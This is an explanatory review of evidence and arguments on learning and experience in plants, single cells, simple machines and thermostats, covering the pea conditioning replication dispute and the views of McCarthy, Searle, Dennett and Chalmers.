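The lasting effects are harder to explain by sensor adaptation. Six days later, plants in dim light behaved as they had at the end of training, while the effect in brighter light had declined by 23 per cent. The team also moved plants from dim to brighter light or the reverse, in groups of 13 that included five controls. After 28 days without disturbance, the plants that had trained in dim light still kept their leaves open. These tests have the same weakness as the shake test, because a plant that can habituate within six drops might have learned again during the series. The team acknowledges this for the six-day test, but adds that some plants did not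 close fully when dropped and that others reopened after two or three drops, which suggests some memory. Measuring every plant after the first drop would have shown whether the plants remembered their training or learned again.

The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2018 that the evidence for habituation was insufficient. In *Plants learn and remember*, Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2018) replied that the response was specific to the stimulus and distinct from fatigue and sensory adaptation. The experiment makes fatigue an unlikely explanation, but it provides less complete evidence against sensory adaptation.

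### Peas, fans and blue light

The best-known claim for associative learning in a plant comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016). Young peas bend toward blue light, so the experiment used blue light as the unconditioned stimulus and a small fan as the cue. The team grew each seedling in the dark beneath a Y-shaped pipe, with a light and a fan that could go on either arm. The seedlings had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session the fan ran alone for an hour, then with the light for half an hour, and then the light ran alone for another half hour.

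For some seedlings the fan was always on the same arm as the light, and for others it was always on the opposite arm. The light kept changing arms between sessions, so only the fan predicted where it would appear. On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, the team gave 26 of them the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light on the arm opposite the one last lit. Another 19 had neither fan nor light.

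All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Of the 26 with a fan, 17 grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. This was 62 per cent of those trained with fan and light together, and 69 per cent of those trained with them apart. In a second experiment, with 83 seedlings, the effect appeared again in plants trained during their daytime, but not in those trained at other phases of their daily cycle. In those groups, only 47 and 20 per cent grew into the predicted arm.

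The fan clearly made a difference in the first experiment, since 17 of 26 is far from none of 19, but it is less clear whether the fan guided the plants. If it had only disrupted their growth toward the last light, they would have chosen an arm at random, and a coin tossed 26 times gives at least 17 heads about 8 per cent of the time. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, raises this possibility and calls it "fan-induced amnesia".

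Markel repeated the experiment with more plants. An observer who took no other part in the work scored the plants in random order without knowing their treatment. In the 2016 study, the two experimenters scored the plants themselves. The table gives the number of plants in each comparison and the p value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect.

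| Training | Gagliano and colleagues, first experiment | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | 13 with fan, 10 undisturbed; p = 0.0027 | 61 with fan, 60 undisturbed; p = 0.335 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | 13 with fan, 9 undisturbed; p = 0.0017 | 42 with fan, 40 undisturbed; p = 0.387 |

So the larger study found no sign that the fan influenced growth. It also failed to reproduce the baseline preference for the arm with the last light. Undisturbed plants favoured that arm only slightly, whereas every undisturbed plant in the original daytime experiments had grown into it. Markel tested separately for a disruptive effect of the fan and found none, but such an effect would be hard to detect in plants that hardly follow the last light. The method also wastes many plants, since about 40 per cent grew too fast or too slowly to count.

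Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that the replication did not test learning. An unconditioned stimulus has to produce its response reliably, as food did in Pavlov's dogs, and Markel's light did not. They suggested that stray light was the cause. Their own mazes stood about 20 centimetres apart in a 5.3-square-metre dark room, while Markel's stood close together in a 1.5-square-metre cabinet, where light could leak between mazes or reflect off the walls.

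In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) accepts that weak growth toward the light made learning harder to detect, and that the closer spacing raised the background light. But each maze's own lamp supplied most of the light that reached its plant, and the stray light was present only while the lamps were on. Markel also finds the original result surprising. Researchers studying growth toward light usually shine it from the side for three hours or more. In the maze, a lamp shone mostly from above for one hour, after earlier sessions with light from the other direction, yet every undisturbed plant grew toward it many hours later.

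Markel also used a different pea variety, because the original was not available. *Associative learning in plants* (2021), by Fatima Cvrčková and a colleague at Charles University in Prague, notes that before training, the original seedlings grew under white fluorescent tubes and Markel's under a mixture of red and blue LEDs. Plants raised under different colours of light can differ in shape and physiology, so the lighting may explain part of the disagreement. The paper adds that if plants learn only under such particular conditions, the ability may matter little to them in nature.

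Nobody appears to have reproduced the original result independently. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed. Researchers at the University of Murcia in Spain describe a project to repeat the experiment with seeds from the original team, time-lapse photography and an analysis plan fixed in advance. They object that opaque mazes hide how the plants move, so a shoot's final position cannot establish whether the plant learned. They have so far published a list of difficulties, and MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* counts 11, from germination to the design of the apparatus. Even so, *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a review of plant memory, cites the pea experiment as showing that plants can form associations.

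The rest of the literature gives the claim little support. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of plant-conditioning studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found mixed results and no replication of the positive ones. It also examines an attempt to teach wild strawberries to associate light or shade with rich soil. Plants trained in the light later put more biomass into lit patches, as predicted, but not more offshoots. A chemical treatment meant to erase learning had only one significant effect, which was the opposite of the one predicted.

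*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a review of the debate over plant intelligence, suggests that the disputes are less about the evidence than about how to describe it. That is true of wound signals, which biologists largely agree exist, but the pea dispute is about whether the effect exists at all.

### Learning in single cells

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that can spread over a whole dish. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* describes how, in a maze with food at two exits, the mould withdraws from the dead ends until only the shortest connection remains. This solves a problem but need not involve learning. Solé and colleagues explain that tubes carrying more fluid grow and others shrink, so the shape of the maze determines which tubes remain.

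In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested *Physarum* for habituation. Each cell had to cross a jelly bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. Slime moulds avoid both substances, but the doses used were harmless. The cells hesitated at first, but after several days of training they crossed about as quickly as cells on a plain bridge. Cells trained on quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they had not just become less cautious in general. After two days without the substance, their aversion returned.

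These results match habituation, but sensors that had adapted only to quinine could produce similar behaviour. Dussutour's group later found that slime moulds that grew used to salt had absorbed some of it, and the salt inside the cell seemed to act as the memory.

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself and filters food from the water. In the early 1900s the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that it responds to repeated irritation with a series of different actions. A later attempt to repeat his work failed, but it used a different species. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena returned to the original species and squirted tiny plastic beads at the cells. Individuals varied, but they tended to bend away or reverse the beating of their hairs before they contracted, and to contract before they let go and swam off. After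 contracting, a cell seemed about equally likely to contract again or leave. So a cell's response to the same stimulus depends on what it has already done, though this is neither ordinary habituation nor associative learning.

Another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, does habituate to taps. The average response across many cells fades gradually. In 2023 Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues tracked individual cells and found that each switched abruptly from likely to contract to unlikely to contract. The average fell smoothly because the cells switched at different times. A stronger tap still made habituated cells contract, which rules out exhaustion as the cause.

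Associative learning is more controversial. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues write in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that early twentieth-century debate ended in a consensus that single cells can habituate but cannot learn associations. Scientists dismissed contrary experiments as unrepeatable or found other explanations for them. Gershman and colleagues want to reopen the question, largely because of work by the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber in the 1950s.

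Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. Later she lowered a clean wire, and more cells gathered on it than in dishes where the wire had never carried food. Critics replied that bacteria left in the water could have drawn the cells to that spot, with no memory involved. Gershman and colleagues think such criticisms deserve a second look, but they reassessed old results without repeating the experiments.

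Other experiments have similar gaps. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (Fernando, Liekens and colleagues, 2009) discusses a study that paired a vibration with an electric shock until *Paramecium* avoided the vibration alone. The study lacked the controls needed to rule out sensitisation. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, used an electric field as the cue and a chemical attractant as the unconditioned stimulus. Amoebae normally crawled toward the negative electrode. After the team placed the attractant at the positive electrode, many crawled toward that electrode in the field alone, for 44 minutes on average. An independent laboratory would need to repeat this result before it could overturn the older consensus.

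Human cells outside the brain also show one feature of animal memory. People remember material better if they spread their study over several sessions than if they do it all at once. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin, Thomas Carew and colleagues tested for a similar effect in cell lines derived from a human kidney and a nerve-tissue tumour. They engineered the cells to glow when a memory-related gene switch was on, and gave them chemicals that activate signalling pathways involved in memory. Four three-minute pulses of the chemicals, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger glow a day later than a single twelve-minute pulse. The result concerns the chemistry that stores a trace of the pulses, not habituation or conditioning, because the cells had no cue to associate with anything and no behaviour to change.

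### Gene networks in simulation

Genes switch one another on and off through the proteins they encode, and biologists model these interactions with systems of equations. Michael Levin's group at Tufts University uses computer simulations to test published models of this kind for conditioning. The researchers choose one component of the network as the response, then look for a second component that raises the response when stimulated and a third that does not. They stimulate the second and third together, let the network settle, and then stimulate the third alone. The model passes the test if the response now rises.

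A brain is thought to store associations by strengthening connections between cells, but in these models the connections stay fixed. The memory lies in the state in which the network settles. A small invented circuit shows how this can happen:

1. Signal A always causes the response. Signal B causes it only if a protein, M, is present.
2. M is absent at first, so B alone does nothing.
3. The cell starts to make M only when A and B arrive together. From then on, M keeps its own gene switched on.
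4. After one pairing, B alone causes the response.

The circuit also passes the control for sensitisation, because M stays absent no matter how many times A and B occur separately. However, the association is permanent once formed, and it is the only one the circuit can learn. *Associative learning in plants* cites theoretical work showing that any gene network with two-state switches can in principle form and store associations. Such networks occur in every kind of cell, so cells and plants could in principle learn by association, but this does not show that they do.

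Levin's group reported in 2021 that gene network models drawn from many organisms showed several kinds of memory, including conditioning. In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin asked whether training also changes how integrated a network is. They measured causal emergence, an estimate of how much the state of the whole network predicts about its future beyond what its parts predict separately. On average, it rose after the simulated networks were conditioned. The researchers trained equations rather than cells, so their results are predictions that would need testing in living tissue. A rise in causal emergence is also a sign of experience only if a theory links the two.

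### A device with one adjustable weight

An engineer can build classical conditioning into a very simple machine. Imagine a garden awning that folds away when its rain sensor gets wet. It also has a wind sensor, which has no effect at first. Let R be 1 if rain falls during an episode of weather and 0 if not, and let G be 1 if there is a gust and 0 if not. The awning folds if

R + wG ≥ 0.5

where w is a stored number, the weight, that starts at 0. After each episode the device adjusts it by

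change in w = 0.3 × G × (R − w)

Rain alone gives 1, so the awning folds, but a gust alone gives 0 and leaves it open. Suppose gusts come just before rain. The first pairing raises w from 0 to 0.3, and the second adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, bringing it to 0.51. The next gust folds the awning before any rain falls.

The device also passes the control for sensitisation. If it gets as many gusts and showers as before, but never together, w stays at 0, because R and w are both 0 in a gust without rain and G is 0 in rain without a gust. It also shows extinction, the fading of a conditioned response when the cue stops predicting anything. After five pairings w is about 0.83. If dry gusts follow, w falls to 0.58 after the first and 0.41 after the second, so the awning folds for the first two gusts but not for the third.

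The rule is a one-cue version of a model of animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It also resembles the equation for methylation in bacteria. In both, a stored quantity changes in proportion to an error until the error is gone. In the awning, the error is the difference between what happened and the prediction based on the weight.

Passing the test therefore shows that a system can store a relation between two events and use it later, but not that the system is complex in any of the usual senses, since the awning needs only two sensors, a motor, a few arithmetic operations and one number. The awning cannot learn that gusts bring rain only in the evening, or that a bell predicts a gust, because it has no way to represent either fact. Experiments that test for these abilities would distinguish the awning from a dog, but a simple pairing test does not.

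### Is conditioning a sign of consciousness?

Mallatt and colleagues argue that even a successful replication of the pea experiment would not be evidence that peas are conscious, because classical conditioning does not require consciousness. In the sea hare *Aplysia*, for example, changes in the connections along a simple reflex pathway are enough to explain the conditioning.

Their clearest evidence comes from rats whose spinal cords experimenters had cut off from the brain. In an experiment on Pavlovian conditioning, a mild shock to the leg came just before a shock to the tail, and the tail shock dulled the tail's reflex response to heat. After training, the leg shock alone dulled the response. In an experiment on operant learning, a rat's leg received a shock whenever it sank low enough for an electrode to touch salt water. The leg gradually stayed up for longer. If an isolated spinal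 cord feels nothing, neither kind of learning is enough for experience.

The argument depends on the premise that the spinal cord is not conscious, which Mallatt and colleagues say they adopt as the dominant view. A biopsychist, who thinks that every living thing feels, might extend that claim to living tissue and reject the premise. But they would credit the cord with feeling because it is alive, whether or not it had learned, so the learning would still not be the evidence.

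Humans seem to offer a more direct test, because they can report what they noticed. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye, and later asked them about the order of events. When the tone lasted until the puff, even people who hadn't noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink at the tone. When a short silence separated the two, only people who had noticed this relation learned to blink. On this evidence, conditioning across a gap requires awareness, though the simplest conditioning does not.

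Peter Lovibond and David Shanks disputed the first half of that conclusion in 2002. Questions asked after an experiment can miss knowledge that people had during it but then forgot, or held in a form the questions did not cover. In their review, studies with more sensitive measures mostly found that learning was accompanied by awareness. In 2020, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard similarly found no convincing evidence that fear conditioning occurs without awareness.

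The human studies also test for awareness of one relation, that the tone predicts the puff, rather than for consciousness in general. A volunteer who never notices this relation is still awake, hears the tone and feels the air. Even if the unaware learning is real, it shows only that a person can learn a relation without being conscious of it. And if Lovibond and Shanks are right that conditioning goes with awareness in humans, that doesn't show that it does in a pea or an awning.

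Maher (2020), in *Experiment Rather Than Define*, argues that definitions of consciousness start from the human case and cannot settle what would count as experience in a plant. He proposes that researchers instead apply the concepts of psychology to plants in a long series of tests, including tests of other kinds of associative learning, to see whether those concepts are useful. His argument supports doing more experiments, but it does not make a single positive result evidence of feeling. Markel hopes that someone will reproduce the pea result, but also holds that learning does not imply consciousness. Biologists who use learning as a marker of consciousness tend to require much more than a simple pairing. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, for example, look for what they call unlimited associative learning.

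A failure to learn is weak evidence that something cannot feel. In Clark and Squire's experiment, patients with severe amnesia did not learn to blink at a tone when a silence separated it from the puff of air that followed, but they could still feel the air on their eyes.

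## Does a thermostat have beliefs or experiences?

A thermostat is simpler than any of the systems that might learn, but some serious writers have said that it has beliefs, and others that it has experiences. These are separate claims. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, though on the usual view she experiences nothing. A newborn baby may feel hunger before it has any beliefs about food.

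### McCarthy's three beliefs

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known case for ascribing beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that describing a machine in mental terms is legitimate if the description gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

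McCarthy considers a thermostat that turns the heat on a degree below the set point and off a degree above it. He ascribes to it only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the Battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. It has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing the thermostat.

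McCarthy thought that the beliefs people ascribe to a machine should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with what the machine detects, and lead to actions that serve its goals. People should also ascribe no more beliefs than the machine's behaviour requires. A stone gets none, because it does nothing that a belief would help to explain. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, even though a car has more parts than a thermostat, so complexity in that sense is not the test.

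McCarthy admitted that the benefit was modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and that he made the claim partly as a provocation. Still, he thought the description had some use, because the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; the system had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck.

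### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle discussed McCarthy's claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the paper that introduced his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. Searle argued that talk of thermostats "perceiving" things is metaphor. Tools are extensions of human purposes, he explained, so people naturally describe them in terms that apply literally only to their users.

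Searle objects to saying that thermostats literally have beliefs, because a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from everything else. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that people do, he argues, then so do the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. Mind would be everywhere, and the theory could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He adds that for a thermostat to have real beliefs, they would need content and conditions under which they would be true, and they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious.

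Searle's objection rests on the premise that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not. He says he asserts this "without argument", and he treats any theory that denies it as refuted. Most people share the premise, but McCarthy did not, so the objection gave McCarthy no reason to change his mind.

In a short reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied having ascribed beliefs to all machinery. He ascribed belief only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system, and he did not think that light switches and telephones qualified. His theory therefore distinguishes believers from other things, but it counts thermostats as believers, along with people. He gave the example of telling a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already understands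 "fool" and "think", and can use them to predict what will happen.

He also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if collections never had more than one member, but a general theory of numbers has to include 0 and 1. In the same way, a general theory of belief should cover the simplest cases, even if they are dull.

The candle also bears on Searle's list, because it puts the thermostat in a state that is wrong about the room. That state would be right if the room were different, so in this respect the thermostat has a crude version of what Searle asks for. It has nothing like a nervous or superstitious belief, but people can dispute whether such qualities are essential to belief or merely common in human believers.

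### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) offers a general test for whether something has beliefs. The test uses a method of prediction that he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs to satisfy those wants. In Dennett's view, to be a believer is just to behave in ways that this method predicts reliably and extensively.

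The test does not count everything as a believer, because attributing beliefs to a thing must help predict what it does. Dennett imagines someone saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that without the invented beliefs.

A thermostat is a harder case, because an engineer can also predict it well without mentioning beliefs. Dennett considers the same worry about humans. Martians who knew enough physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without thinking of the broker as believing or wanting anything. But the broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements and words, and the market would respond in much the same way to all of them. Martians who saw only particles would miss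 this pattern. Dennett thinks the pattern is objective and exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

He then grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but soon decides that this is too generous. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its state a belief about temperature rather than water level. The same difficulty arises for the heated room and the swimming bacterium, since one equation for integral feedback fits both.

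Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it an eye to recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

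Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Nobody could expect this thermostat to work on a water tank, because most of its abilities would have nothing to apply to. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states remains in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. The differences are of degree, but so large that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding a person.

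This is one answer to Searle's demand for a distinction. People have more connections with their surroundings than thermostats do, and those connections fix more tightly what their states are about. Searle would probably reject this answer, because he wants the difference between the mental and the nonmental to be intrinsic to a system, whereas Dennett's test depends on how well a certain style of interpretation works.

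Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who sided with Dennett on most points, thought the test should be stricter. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs is justified only if it unites pieces of behaviour that otherwise have little in common. An animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. In each case it does something likely to get it food, and this unites the episodes. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not meet the condition. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation.

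The ordinary thermostat resembles the creature with the tentacles. McCarthy was right that his description fits thermostats of every construction, but the simpler statement that they turn on the heat when the room is cold also fits them all. *E. coli* does only slightly better, since it responds to many stimuli but has only one kind of response. Dennett's enriched thermostat could pass. It would respond differently to a shivering visitor, a spoken complaint and a low fuel tank, and the best summary of these responses might be that it wants to keep the room warm.

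Bennett's condition accounts for both sides of the dispute. The belief description fits a thermostat, as McCarthy and Dennett noticed, but people find it empty because a simpler description explains just as much. On this view, belief requires complexity, meaning richness of behaviour.

### Chalmers's argument about experience

These tests for belief do not mention experience. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the thermostat in relation to experience in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd, also a philosopher, had proposed that a small artificial neural network could serve as a model of conscious experience. His example was NETtalk, which learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Chalmers asks, partly in jest, why a thermostat could not serve as a model too. Both take an input, transform it and produce an output, and both make distinctions,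 NETtalk between speech sounds and the thermostat between hot and cold.

In the serious part of the commentary, Chalmers looks for the kind of processing that experience requires. He rejects the ability to report an experience as too demanding a requirement, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they cannot report. He also finds introspection, the ability to think about one's own mental states, too demanding. People seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about those experiences, and a dog might see things without having a concept of seeing.

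Chalmers then asks what seems essential to human colour vision. He answers that the visual system makes certain discriminations and makes the information available to "the overall system" for controlling behaviour. Very simple systems might share this basic kind of processing. A thermostat discriminates between temperatures and acts on the difference, so Chalmers concludes that it is "just possible" that there is something it is like to be one.

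Chalmers thinks it is not enough to say that a thermostat is too simple to have experiences, because complexity never matters in itself. Life requires complex systems because adaptation and reproduction do. If experience also requires complexity, it must be because complexity makes some further property possible, and anyone who makes this claim should say what that property is. This demand is fair, because a chain of a million copying units has many parts, but few people would expect it to feel anything.

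In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers approaches the thermostat by starting with humans and considering simpler and simpler animals. Mice make many perceptual distinctions, and it is natural to suppose that their experiences contain matching distinctions. The same reasoning applies to lizards, fish and slugs, with fewer distinctions each time. If experience stopped somewhere along this series while perception continued, either a fairly rich experience would vanish suddenly, or some animals would have experiences much poorer than their perception. Chalmers finds it at least as plausible that experience gets simpler as perception does. The simplest experience would then belong to something with the simplest perception, such as a thermostat.

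Chalmers also connects this with a speculative theory of information. In his sense, a system carries information when it can be in different states with different effects, and perhaps every such state has a corresponding experience. His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so it would have three different experiences. He compares them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, but says that even this comparison is far too rich. At most there would be something like a "flash", without any thought or concept. He does not claim that a thermostat can think, and he says that it is not in the least intelligent.

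Much of Chalmers's discussion responds to the feeling that it is crazy to think a thermostat could have experiences. One objection is that a thermostat has no room for consciousness, since its workings are fully known and none of them is an experience. Chalmers replies that the same will be true of brains once scientists understand them completely. Another objection is that a person can build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in, but parents also produce a child's brain without adding consciousness as a separate ingredient.

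Chalmers says that the descent from mice to thermostats is not "any sort of demonstration" that thermostats have experiences. They might instead have what he calls protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences but could make up experiences when combined in the right way. If thermostats do have experiences, then experience is probably found wherever one thing causes another, a kind of panpsychism he regards as "very much open". He also allows that the correct theory might restrict which information counts, perhaps excluding thermostats, though he guesses that they might still qualify.

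### What the argument establishes

The argument brings out a conflict between three claims:

1. Any system that discriminates between conditions and uses the difference to control its behaviour has experiences.
2. A thermostat does this.
3. A thermostat has no experiences.

At least one of these claims must be false. Chalmers is willing to give up the third. Someone more confident of the third than of the first can instead reject the first and conclude that discrimination and control are not enough for experience.

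The first claim also has less support than it may seem to. Chalmers shows that experience probably does not require report or introspection, but it does not follow that whatever remains is sufficient for experience. A bird need not sing or fly, but not every two-legged creature is a bird. Discrimination might be one of several requirements, and the others might be things the commentary does not consider.

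The dreamless sleeper seems to feel nothing, yet her breathing still responds to carbon dioxide. This is a reason to doubt the first claim, because her body does what the claim requires. Chalmers discusses unconscious processing of this general kind. He says that if all information comes with experience, then the experiences that go with such processing belong to some subject other than the person. This keeps the claim consistent but implies that one brain contains many subjects, which Chalmers finds more counterintuitive than a thermostat with experiences.

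Chalmers's own conclusion in the commentary is that, even if small networks were conscious, a description of their processing would not explain why it comes with experience, and neither would a description of a larger network. This is compatible with functional organisation being sufficient for experience. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious person would have the same kind of experience, whatever its material. He thinks that laws of nature connect functional organisation to experience, and that the functional description alone does not explain the connection. So one can accept his point about explanation and still believe that thermostats feel nothing, because the laws might apply only to some kinds of organisation.

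Searle would look for the missing requirement in biology. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997), a review of the book, Searle objected that for Chalmers everything in the universe "gives rise" to consciousness, so the specific biology of brains plays no special part in producing pain. That overstates the book, which leaves open whether everything gives rise to consciousness. Chalmers answered in his *Response to Searle* (1997) that "one person's obvious truth is another person's absurdity", and asked which of the brain's properties cause consciousness. Searle needs an answer to exclude the thermostat on principle, because he had accepted in 1980 that chemistry unlike the brain's might also produce a mind.

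### Was a richer function dropped too early?

A functionalist can reject the first claim without turning to biology. Chalmers's account of colour vision relies heavily on the phrase "the overall system". When a driver sees a red light, the information can make her brake, but she can also mention the light to a passenger, remember it the next day, or drive through it on purpose because an ambulance is behind her. Many processes can use the information, and what she does with it depends on her other information and aims. In a thermostat, the temperature reading is used only to work the switch, so there is hardly any "overall system" to receive it.

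On this view, experience requires a whole system to use information flexibly, and Chalmers moved too quickly from report and introspection to bare discrimination. A dog that sees a ball can chase it, ignore it, or look for it later behind the sofa, all without language or thoughts about its own mind. The proposal also meets his demand about complexity, because flexible use is a property that complexity makes possible. It weakens the argument from simpler and simpler animals too. If experience depends on flexible use, it might become poorer as flexibility declines and be absent in a device that has none.

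Chalmers had considered a similar idea. He says that the information most directly connected with his own experience is the information available for "global control", meaning control of the whole system. But he doubts that global control could appear in a fundamental law of nature, because the notion is too vague and because one must pick out a system, such as a person or a brain, before one can say what is global to it. This objection has force for someone who thinks that experience is a basic feature of the world, but much less for someone who thinks that it resembles life or digestion, which are real although no law of physics mentions them.

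Defenders of the richer condition have to say how many uses are enough and what makes them flexible, because a network of a few units may meet a loose version (the small network argument). Much of the evidence for the condition comes from humans, who can report which information they experienced, so it is hard to separate flexible use from the ability to report. Other theories name a different property, such as integrated information. None of these theories explains why the chosen property should come with experience, which is Chalmers's question. But a defender of flexible use needs only a reason to treat the thermostat and the dog differently, and the dog's many uses for what it sees are such a reason.

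The conscious thermostat that Chalmers imagines has three different experiences, but he gives no reason to think that any of them would be pleasant or unpleasant. The state that leads to heating, for example, need not feel like being cold. A thermostat could therefore be conscious without being sentient or able to suffer. Whether it could have interests without any experience is a separate question.

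## Do plants and single cells have experiences, and what minimum do biologists propose?

Some biologists and philosophers think plants may have experiences, and a few think every living cell does. Critics reply that experience requires a nervous system of a certain kind, and some have proposed tests to identify the animals that have one. Writers on both sides often use "sentience" for any experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

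### The case for plants

In *Consciousness and cognition in plants* (2021), the philosophers Segundo-Ortin and Calvo review evidence of flexible behaviour and electrical signalling in plants. They say they want to start an informed debate, not to prove that plants are conscious. In *Plant sentience?* (2023), they argue that scientists should take seriously the hypothesis that plants are sentient. They think people dismiss it because they wrongly assume that plant behaviour is hardwired and underestimate what plants do with electrical signals.

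Many of their examples concern where a plant grows. Dodder, a parasitic vine without chlorophyll, finds its hosts by scent. When researchers offered it tomato and wheat together, it grew toward the tomato, the more nutritious host. In another experiment, Dener and colleagues divided the roots of pea plants between a pot with a constant supply of nutrients and a pot with a variable supply. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when its supply met their needs, and more in the variable pot when it didn't. The risk makes sense because a plant that needs 5 units of a nutrient will fail on a steady 3, but may survive on a supply that sometimes reaches 6.

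The leaves of *Boquila trifoliolata*, a South American vine, come to resemble those of the plant it climbs, and a single vine can mimic two hosts in turn. Proposed explanations include airborne chemicals and a primitive form of vision.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue indirectly from such examples. A plant often has to combine several kinds of information before it grows in one direction, and it usually cannot undo the growth. If experience helps animals combine information and choose well, it might help plants too. If experience is a biological adaptation, evolution could have produced it more than once, in tissues other than brains.

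They suggest that the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar around a plant, might perform some functions of a nervous system. It also carries electrical signals over long distances, and plants contain several substances that carry signals between nerve cells in animals, including glutamate, dopamine and serotonin. They add that anaesthetics stop a Venus flytrap from closing and *Mimosa* from folding its leaves. Since these drugs remove awareness in humans, they argue, the drugs might also remove it in plants.

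### The case for cells

The psychologist Arthur Reber proposed in 2016 that consciousness began with the first cells. He has since developed this "cellular basis of consciousness" (CBC) theory with the plant biologist František Baluška, William Miller and others. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023), Reber, Miller and colleagues hold that every living organism is conscious and self-aware, and has experiences that feel good or bad. This is a form of biopsychism, but it attributes more to bacteria than the bare capacity to feel.

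One argument for the theory is that organisms could not survive without sentience. Baluška and Reber wrote in 2019 that every organism has to interact with its surroundings, and that one without sentience would be an "evolutionary dead end".

Another argument concerns the origin of consciousness. If bacteria feel nothing and dogs feel something, feeling must have appeared somewhere on the evolutionary path between them. Reber calls the difficulty of explaining this step the "emergentist's dilemma" and avoids it by concluding that feeling was there from the start. The paper *Neurobiological emergentism* instead distinguishes sensing from feeling. It argues that single cells evolved the ability to sense their surroundings without any nervous system, and that sentience emerged only later, in some animals.

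Reber's solution also leaves a similar step unexplained, though it may have the advantage of specifying where the step happened. The first cell formed from molecules. A panpsychist can say that the molecules already felt something, but anyone who thinks that feeling began with life must explain how it appeared when they came together.

Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, look for a mechanism of consciousness in the cell's own structures, such as its electrically excitable membrane, its internal skeleton and certain flexible proteins. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, object that nobody has plausibly explained how such structures would produce experience. Nobody has fully explained how brains produce it either, but there is direct evidence that brains are involved. Damage to certain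 brain regions alters or removes consciousness, and electrical stimulation of those regions causes sensations that people can report.

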